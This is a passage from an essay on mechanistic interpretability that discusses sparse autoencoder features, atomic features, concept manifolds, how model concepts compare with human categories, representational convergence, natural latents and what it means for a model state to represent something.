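The third prediction concerns broad and narrow features. If larger SAEs only split latents more finely, they should lose the broad ones. According to the theory, a sufficiently large SAE has both. Peng and colleagues tested this with the first letters of words, with continents and countries, and with the classification of living things from kingdom down to genus. On average, the best latent for a category identified it most accurately at size 65,536 or 131,072, at every level of all three hierarchies. (For cities, they had to embed questions such as "what continent is Lima in", because no SAE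 reliably detected the continent from the name alone.)

Some broad latents got worse before they got better. The next table shows how often the best Gemini latent for words starting with A was active on words with particular second letters:

| Size | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

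At size 2,048, separate latents had replaced the general latent on most words beginning with "ab-", "ap-" and "as-", but at the largest size the general latent was back. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed 128 active latents, the same as the largest, instead of 32 or 64. This suggests that splitting comes mostly from limiting active latents too tightly.

### A budget for pets

The theory explains the dip with what Peng and colleagues call molecules, latents whose directions mix several atoms. Suppose that PET, CAT and DOG are atoms with perpendicular directions, and that every text about a pet is about either a cat or a dog. A text about a dog then has PET and DOG, each with strength 1. What the SAE learns depends on how many latents it has to spare for this family:

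| Latents to spare | What they stand for | Copy of a text about a dog | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PET with some CAT and some DOG | PET + ½ CAT + ½ DOG | 1 |
| 2 | PET + CAT, PET + DOG | PET + DOG | 1 |
| 3 | PET, CAT, DOG | PET + DOG | 2 |

With one latent, the SAE can detect pets but can't tell cats from dogs. With two, it can tell them apart, but no latent is active for both. With three, it again has a latent for pets in general.

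The table doesn't show why an SAE would use the third latent, since two already give perfect copies with only one active per text. The third helps only if the strengths vary separately. In an article about pet ownership that mentions a dog in passing, PET might have strength 1 and DOG 0.2. The best copy using PET + DOG gives each a strength of 0.6, for a squared error of 0.32. Separate latents for PET and DOG would copy the vector perfectly, as long as the SAE could have both active at once.

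Peng and colleagues also assume that DOG can be stronger than PET in some texts. If it never could be, an SAE could keep the PET + DOG latent alongside the PET latent and reduce the PET latent's strength to compensate. In a text where both features have strength 1, the PET latent would then be inactive, which is the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found. So their explanation depends on what "strength" means for a broad feature and a narrow one, which the postulate does not specify.

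DOG never occurs without PET in this example, which violates the assumptions of both theorems. A third theorem covers families in which a parent always occurs with exactly one of two children. It guarantees that a large enough SAE will have latents that are active on nearly the same texts as the parent and each child, but it doesn't guarantee the latents' directions.

To see why, let PET have the direction (1, 0) and DOG the direction (0.6, 0.8). A text with strength 1 for both has the vector (1.6, 0.8). We get the same vector if DOG has the direction (0, 1), with a strength of 0.8 for DOG and 1.6 for PET. Both descriptions have the same features active on the same texts. DOG's direction lies partly along PET in the first, as if DOG contained PET, but has no component along PET in the second, like the placeholder CANINE that we used for whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. So even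 if the theory is right, we can't use it to tell whether DOG has PET as a part or merely always occurs with it.

Peng and colleagues also looked for molecules in real SAEs. One latent in the Gemini SAE of size 4,096 is active both on "what is the importance of data transformation?" and on a question about Autobots, which are robots in the Transformers films. They wrote its direction as a weighted sum of 17 directions from the largest SAE. The five with the largest positive weights are for transforming, the Transformers franchise, change, electrical transformers and the matrices used in geometry. These five directions make sense, as did many of the sums that meta-SAEs gave for latents in GPT-2.

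However, this method treats the latents of the largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, and an SAE with millions of latents might split them again. These latents may still be closer to atoms than those of smaller SAEs. The median cosine similarity between the directions for beginnings such as "ap-" and "ad-" fell from 0.144 at size 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072, as we would expect if molecules that shared an atom had separated.

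### The same features in two models

The postulate is about one model at a time. Peng and colleagues also suggest that different models may share atomic features, even though each model encodes them in different directions. They call these hypothetical shared features "platonic atoms". The abstract of an earlier version, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, lists features shared across models as a fourth prediction. The later version presents this as a stronger hypothesis, which seems right, since the postulate doesn't imply it.

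Gemini's and Nemotron's vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so we can't compare their directions. Peng and colleagues instead compared how strongly latents activated on 89 million texts that both models had processed. They paired latents one to one between the two largest SAEs. About 11,000 pairs (8% of the 131,072 latents in each SAE) had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one of at least 0.5. One pair responds to trade tariffs and protectionism, with a correlation of 0.65, and another to half-angle formulas in trigonometry, with a correlation of 0.58.

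Thousands of latents correspond well between the two separately built models, but most don't. Larger SAEs had more of these pairs, though the pairs made up a smaller fraction of the latents. Some of the agreement probably comes from the texts, because the SAEs for both models were trained on nearly the same collection. Repeating the comparison with an untrained model would show how much.

All these results come from embedding models. A text generator's inner layers also have to track grammar, spelling and what is likely to come next, so they may be structured differently. Peng and colleagues say that testing such layers is the natural next step.

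### Crowded latents

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues compared SAEs trained with three different seeds on an inner layer of Pythia-70m, a small language model. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs, again with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 64% of latents were stable with at most 64 active latents, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. Most latents in the last case were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

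The atomic theory can accommodate this collapse. Pythia-70m's vectors have 512 numbers, so at most 512 directions can be independent. The theory requires any 2*k* directions to be independent, so the limit *k* can be at most 256. But the theory is hard to refute, because nobody knows the correct limit for a real model. A defender can attribute splitting to a limit that was too low and instability to one that was too high. Peng and colleagues mention a proposal that might determine the limit independently, by checking whether the learned directions are close to perpendicular.

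Lim and colleagues then looked for signs of stability that they could measure without training several SAEs. The best was what they call neighbour crowding, a latent's average cosine similarity to the ten closest latents in its own SAE. Given a random stable latent and a random unstable one, the stable latent is more crowded about 82% of the time, but more frequently active only 61% of the time. The crowding result surprised them, because they had expected the directions that every SAE has to find to be isolated.

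The matches seem to be genuine, so crowded latents probably don't look stable just because there are many directions near them for another SAE to hit. In a comparison of when latents were active, the median correlation between a latent and its match was 0.90, whereas for the second-best match it was no more than 0.03.

Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every SAE finds. On the molecular account, the crowding could also be due to molecules that share atoms. PET + CAT and PET + DOG, for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share PET. Any SAE with two latents available for pets should learn these same two, whatever its seed. If so, a latent can be stable across seeds without being atomic. Persistence across sizes is a better test, because molecules should break up in a larger SAE.

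Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 partly fit the recovery principle. They trained 96 SAEs with different seeds, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. Most reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none, and the stable ones were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones. We would expect this if SAEs reliably find common atoms but not rare ones.

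The unstable latents tended to lie in the same region of the space for every seed, so a classifier trained to recognise them in one SAE worked about equally well on another. This fits the view that each SAE divides the same region differently, but a fixed set of rare atoms could also lie there. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether much larger SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same latents in that region.

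*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a competing theory that uses the word "atom". It requires atoms to explain a model's internal activity accurately and to remain clear when the model processes different texts. Neither neurons nor ordinary learned features fully meet this standard, but the paper's method finds better candidates in Gemma and Llama models. Peng and colleagues require only larger SAEs with suitable limits, not a new kind of unit.

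### Curved concepts

A more basic objection is that some concepts may not have directions of their own. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) replace the directions in the linear representation hypothesis with manifolds, which are curves or curved surfaces. A vector is then a sum of points, one from each manifold relevant to the text. The usual hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. They use the manifold version as a working model and don't claim that real networks satisfy it exactly.

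In an inner layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days of the week and colours. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. When they moved the vector gradually from one value to the next, the model's answers changed smoothly. For days, this is weak evidence of a continuous curve, because the probabilities could shift gradually from Wednesday to Thursday even if the model represented the days as separate states, as Gupta and colleagues concluded. Temperatures and colours are better examples because they have real values in between.

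Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. It can use a small group of latents that are all active at every point and whose activation strengths give the position, or it can tile the manifold, with each latent covering a small part. They found that SAEs usually mix the two, which makes the shape hard to see from single latents. If they are right, SAEs trained from different seeds should learn different latents, because the same surface can be tiled in many equally good ways. Peng and colleagues cite related work by Fel and others from June 2026 on "block-sparse" methods for capturing manifolds in visual concepts.

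Peng and colleagues reply that atomic features can produce curves. They recorded the strengths of twelve month-related latents from the largest Gemini SAE for all 366 dates in a leap year. The strengths alone, without the latents' directions, reproduced the curved arrangement of the dates. They did the same for colours, with eight latents and 374 colour codes. The colour latents also responded to colour words in several languages and to paintings. Peng and colleagues chose the latents and filtered the colours after exploring the data, so the examples show that atomic features can produce curves, but not how often they do.

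The examples also fit the rival account, since twelve latents that each cover part of the year could be tiles. The accounts differ in what should happen as SAEs grow. If the colour latents are atoms, a large enough SAE should stop adding new ones around the circle of hues, whereas if they are tiles, it could keep dividing the circle into smaller pieces.

A curve can also satisfy the postulate without having unique atoms. Suppose the vectors for all hues form a circle in a plane that doesn't pass through zero. If we draw a triangle around the circle, we can write every hue as a weighted sum of the directions to the triangle's corners, with no negative weights. But any other triangle around the circle works too. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply because the three directions always occur together, which violates the richness assumption. As with kesses and kings, there are several sets of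 atoms, and the vectors give us no reason to choose one over another.

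## Whether a model's features are human concepts or natural kinds

Suppose that larger and larger SAEs settled on one final list of latents, and that one of these latents was active on texts about kings. A researcher would probably label it "kings". The label could then suggest any of three claims:

- The latent matches a human concept, because it groups and relates things as people do when they think of kings.
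- The latent tracks a natural kind in the world.
- The latent is a kind within the model, a unit that helps us predict and change what the model does.

A latent could match KING perfectly without tracking a natural kind, because KING isn't one. So each claim needs its own evidence. To show that a latent matches a human concept, we compare the model's groupings and judgements with people's. To show that it tracks a kind in the world, we need evidence that it follows how things are rather than just how people write about them. To show that it is a kind within the model, we change the latent and check that this has the same effect in new texts.

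A readable label gives us none of this. Another language model usually writes the label after reading some texts that activate the latent. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a good label lets us predict which other texts will activate the latent, but that this is only a correlation. They add that labels can score highly on tests of this prediction even when the structure they describe is random.

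### Dogs, mammals and trumpets

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied how Google's Gemma model represents a hierarchy of kinds. They took 957 concepts from WordNet, which records which things are kinds of which, and estimated a vector for each. They define a way of measuring angles under which the vector for a narrower concept is the vector for its parent plus a difference perpendicular to the parent. If MAMMAL is (2, 0) and DOG is (2, 1), the difference is (0, 1), so moving from MAMMAL to DOG leaves the MAMMAL part unchanged. This resembles Aristotle's genus and difference. Alternatives on one level, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four. Park and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to Llama 3.

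*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post, objects that both patterns occur practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. A simplified case shows how this could happen. Let "dog", "trumpet", "Tuesday" and "cheese" have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let the vector for a category be the average of its words' vectors:

- All four words: (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)
- "Dog" and "trumpet": (½, ½, 0, 0)
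- The difference: (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼)

The difference is perpendicular to the vector for all four words, so DOG OR TRUMPET passes the test as a subcategory of a meaningless category. Any other selection from the four would pass too. Vectors chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so real word vectors may come close to this case. Simplices are also easy to find, since any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

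A harder test is to predict from the vectors whether one concept is a kind of another. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) finds directions for attributes, and counts one concept as a kind of another if its vector points far enough along the directions for the other's attributes. Measured against WordNet, this method had F1 scores of up to 0.77 for animals in a Llama model and 0.76 for food in Gemma, better than a baseline with random directions. The method can also look for a broader concept that covers two others. For "sparrow" and "robin" it found "avian". For "dog" and "wolf" it found "predator", which is accurate, but a zoologist would more likely group them as "canine".

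So the hierarchy isn't just an artefact of the method. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains where it could come from. In 2013-style word vectors, the directions of greatest variation separate the broad branches of WordNet's tree, and directions of less variation separate the finer ones. The study derives this from how often words appear near one another, and finds the same pattern in language models. On this account, the hierarchy doesn't require exactly perpendicular directions. Nor does it require DOG to contain MAMMAL, because people who had an atomic concept DOG would still write about dogs and other mammals in similar ways.

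### The odd one out

Psychologists can compare concepts without asking anyone for a definition. They show a person photographs of three objects and ask which is least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object affects which two people pair. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because tomatoes and milk are both food. They might not if the third object is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

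*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports that the human data now include 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects by 12,340 people, under half a percent of the billion or so possible sets of three. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects from language models, including some that also process images. They then fitted 66 numbers to each object to predict the judgements. Most of these numbers seemed to stand for something people could recognise, and the objects formed clusters similar to those in human data. The numbers also corresponded to activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, places and faces. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations are "not identical" to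 human ones but share fundamental similarities with them.

We shouldn't expect models to agree perfectly with people, because people don't always agree with each other. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses the agreement between people to estimate that even an ideal predictor would be right about 68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The representations it derived from language models scored below that 68%.

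These experiments compare choices, but a latent is part of the machinery that produces them. One system might reject the table because it isn't food, and another because tables rarely appear in recipes. It helps to compare several tasks, as *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) did with GPT-3, using lists of features, odd-one-out choices and ratings of pairs. The structure behind GPT-3's odd-one-out choices accounted for between 69% and 82% of the variation in the human measures. But GPT-3's own answers were inconsistent across tasks, and the results of one task accounted for less than half the variation in the other two. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the check is still useful, since somebody with a single concept of a tomato should use it in all three tasks.

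### Robins without typicality

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked inside the models. They digitised classic ratings by Rosch and others for 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. For each of more than 40 models, they sorted the items' vectors into groups of similar vectors and compared the groups with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.45 for the vectors at their input and 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million adjustable numbers, scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times larger. Word vectors of the 2013 kind also did about as well as recent models. (Shani and colleagues needed access to the vectors, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.)

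The models did much worse on typicality. If the vectors reflected Rosch's findings, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The rank correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. It was usually even lower in the layers that separated the categories best.

This is evidence that the vectors are arranged differently, but not necessarily that the concepts differ. If typicality isn't part of a concept, as the ratings of odd numbers suggest, then a model can have the concept without representing typicality. The distance between two words' vectors is also a crude measure, and a model that does badly on it could still correctly rate robins as more typical birds than penguins when asked.

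Shani and colleagues also conclude that the models' groups are more efficient than human categories, because they strike a better balance between having few groups and keeping the items in each group similar. I would put less weight on this result, since k-means, the method that formed the groups, searches for groups with as little spread as possible. I would be surprised if categories that people formed for other purposes did better on the same vectors.

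Models differ from people more clearly on concepts that depend on the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people and models on about 4,442 words. Models trained without sensory experience matched people on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but not on features that involve them. Harnad's account of grounding would lead us to expect this.

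### Concepts without words

Comparisons with human categories can't reveal concepts that only the model has. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and argue that we need new words for both. A good new word should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise. As a demonstration, they taught a model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied.

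The demonstration shows that people can add useful words to a model's vocabulary. But length and variety are human concepts, so it doesn't show that models have concepts we lack. Joshi and colleagues cite a better example from 2023, in which Lisa Schut and others improved the play of grandmasters by teaching them concepts from a chess program. If the best players in the world had something to learn, the program probably used patterns they had no word for.

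But we can think of things we have no word for. Nobody had a word for people who are kings or princesses until we invented "kess", and anyone can understand it. Similarly, the base64 latent puzzled Bricken and colleagues at first, but they eventually described it with concepts they already had. A concept we couldn't build from our own would be a far more serious obstacle, and hard to recognise.

### Whether models converge on reality

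If features track kinds in the world, models built in different ways should develop similar features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between things more similarly.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that researchers test this by checking whether two models place the same items close together. They might give photographs to a vision model and captions of those photographs to a language model. If the vision model places the photograph of a king close to those of a queen and a palace, and the language model places the king's caption close to the other two captions, the models place the king similarly. The two models' vectors can have different numbers of dimensions.

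The evidence for convergence depends on how researchers measure it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that more capable models look more alike only if we count how many nearest neighbours they share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) interprets their result to mean that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become easier to find as the space of possible correlations grows.

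It is also unclear what the models would be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but rejects the platonic interpretation. Huh and colleagues describe reality as events with certain probabilities. The critics reply that a set of probabilities isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. A more definite proposal is that the ideal representation would record how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

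PMI(*a*, *b*) = log( *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) )

If crowns appear in 1% of scenes, thrones in 1%, and both together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as chance would predict, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is about 3.9. A model that encoded this would have learned something true. But crowns go with thrones because of custom, while gold's colour goes with its density because of its atomic structure. PMI can't distinguish the two cases because it measures only how often things occur together. Even perfect convergence would therefore give us accurate statistics rather than a list of natural kinds.

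*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a further problem, known to philosophers as the disjunction problem, which Fodor faced with actors in cardboard crowns. Suppose two models each have a feature that is active on both kings and such actors. The features agree perfectly, but that doesn't show whether they represent KING and are wrongly active on the actors, or represent KING OR ACTOR DRESSED AS A KING. The paper suggests studying what a representation does in a task as well as what it correlates with.

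### A stamp and a coin

In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) approach agreement from the other direction, asking when one thinker can be certain that another has the information needed to express its concept. They use "latent" in the statistical sense, for something inferred rather than observed. I call this a hidden variable to avoid confusion with the latents of an SAE.

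Suppose a country issues one stamp and one coin every year. Both show the same member of the royal family, who is equally likely to be the king, the queen, the prince or the princess. The stamp is red or blue and the coin is gold or silver, each at random. A hidden variable is a natural latent for the stamp and the coin if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the hidden variable, the stamp tells us nothing more about the coin. In symbols, *P*(stamp, coin | λ) = *P*(stamp | λ) · *P*(coin | λ).
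- Redundancy: we can work out the hidden variable from the stamp alone and also from the coin alone.

| Hidden variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the person shown | yes | yes |
| Title and colour of the stamp | yes | no |
| Whether the person is male | no | yes |

The title meets both conditions. If the hidden variable also included the stamp's colour, we couldn't work it out from the coin. If it included only the fact that the person is male, we could still learn from the stamp whether the coin shows a king or a prince.

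Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about stamps and coins, and that each uses a hidden variable that satisfies mediation. According to the theorem, Alice can be sure of working out her variable from Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. This condition is sufficient because anything we can learn from the stamp alone and also from the coin alone is something they share, and Bob's variable has to account for everything they share. It is also necessary, because Bob could use the stamp itself or the coin itself as his variable, so Alice must be able to work out hers from either one.

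The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Alice's variable is the title and Bob's is the title plus the colour of the stamp, hers can be worked out from his, but not the other way round. If both variables are natural latents, the guarantee holds in both directions, and the variables differ only in how Alice and Bob name the values.

That difference in naming matters for atomic concepts. Alice might record the title with MALE and MONARCH, and Bob with MALE and KESS. Both pairs record the same natural latent, so the theorem shows that Alice and Bob can translate KING but doesn't determine which pair makes it up.

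Exact natural latents are rare. If one coin in ten showed the wrong person, chosen at random from the other three, the stamp and coin would no longer have an exact natural latent. We could still use the title as an approximation, but the coin would leave about 0.63 of a possible 2 bits of uncertainty about the title on the stamp. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, and by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

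The temperature of a gas is closer to a natural kind. We can estimate it from any moderately large portion of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion by examining a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use such variables, because they are compact and we can recover them from several sources. That is plausible, but the theorem shows only that a network will contain the information, perhaps in a very complicated form, not that it will have a separate direction for temperature.

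### Agreement from shared text

Models might share features only because they learned from the same text. The results on word vectors make this a serious objection, since counting which words occur together is enough to produce much of the hierarchy in WordNet and many of Rosch's categories. Chemists in the early eighteenth century explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. If we trained a hundred models on their books alone, the models would probably all have a feature for phlogiston, but that would give us no reason to think phlogiston exists.

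The theorem about natural latents doesn't remove this difficulty. If Alice and Bob observe two chapters of the same chemistry book, the hidden variable that connects the chapters may be the author's theory of burning. That theory would be a natural latent for the chapters, but we would learn little about fire from it.

Still, text depends partly on the world. People write "heavy" near "gold" because gold is heavy. A vision model trained only on photographs shares no training text with a language model, so agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between two language models. But people choose what to photograph, and they photograph kings disproportionately often. Shared text also doesn't guarantee agreement on every feature, since most latents had no close match when Peng and colleagues compared two models using nearly the same texts.

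Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, rightly says that we should expect different kinds of network to converge if they discover real patterns. But we should also expect them to converge if they all learn the same human classification, so agreement between models is weak evidence of natural kinds on its own. Better evidence would be a feature that predicted something absent from the model's training data, as Mendeleev used his concept of eka-silicon to predict the density of germanium.

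### What a state must do to represent something

Whether a latent is a kind within the model depends on what it does there. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction, from its content, which is what it represents. A list of activations describes the vehicle. To show that its content is KING, we need a theory of what gives a state its content.

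Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For a state that represents kings, they come to this:

- Information: we can tell from the state whether a text is about a king.
- Use: if we remove this information, the model gets worse at tasks that depend on it, such as predicting the word "throne".
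- Misrepresentation: if we copy the information into the model's processing of a text about a gardener, the model becomes more likely to treat the gardener as a king.

Unused information in a model's activations is common enough to be a problem. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, a weekday's position on the circle carried a little information about the hour, but the model hardly used it. The same issue came up in 2023, when researchers announced that their classifiers could read from a model's activations whether a statement was true. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the classifiers didn't generalise well, and argued that a state isn't a belief unless it affects what the model does. Later experiments used better data and changed the states directly.

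The requirement of misrepresentation comes from an old idea in philosophy that something can represent kings only if it can be wrong about them, as a person is when they mistake an actor for a king. But the test doesn't fully determine what a state represents, because copying in a state for KING OR ACTOR DRESSED AS A KING might also make the model predict "throne" in a text about a gardener.

### Predicting the next intervention

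Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models by the kind of evidence they require, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses some requests:

1. If a state predicts which requests the model refuses, we can read refusal from that state. But something earlier in the model may cause both.
2. If changing the state makes the model refuse more often, the state affects refusal on the requests we tested. There may still be other causes of refusal, and the effect may disappear on new kinds of request.
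3. To say what would have made the model refuse a particular request that it granted, we have to know what would have happened in that same case with a different state. The answer may not apply to any other request.

Natural kinds support inferences from old cases to new ones, so a natural kind within a model should have effects that carry over to new texts. Many candidates fail this test. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which researchers could read a property from a direction very accurately but couldn't reliably change the model's behaviour by adjusting that direction. We can't tell a direction for refusal from a direction for refusing only the sorts of request we tested until we try a new sort, just as we can't tell green emeralds from grue ones before 2030.

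Our experiments also limit which kinds we can find. If every cheerful text in the data is about holidays and every gloomy one is about taxes, we can't separate mood from topic. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet.

Philosophers of interpretability disagree about whether a model has only one correct set of units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, although which explanation is best for us depends on our concepts and purposes. Williams and colleagues see no reason to expect one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. If models also have several real levels, feature splitting is a problem only for someone who assumes that only one level is correct.

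I find the comparison with biology persuasive as an argument that features are natural kinds, but not that they are atomic. A heart is a useful unit to a surgeon even though it consists of cells. Similarly, a latent for base64 could let us reliably predict and change a model's behaviour even if a larger SAE replaced it with three narrower ones. The split would show that the latent wasn't atomic under the operations we allowed, but the old latent would still work for every purpose that doesn't require distinguishing letters from digits.
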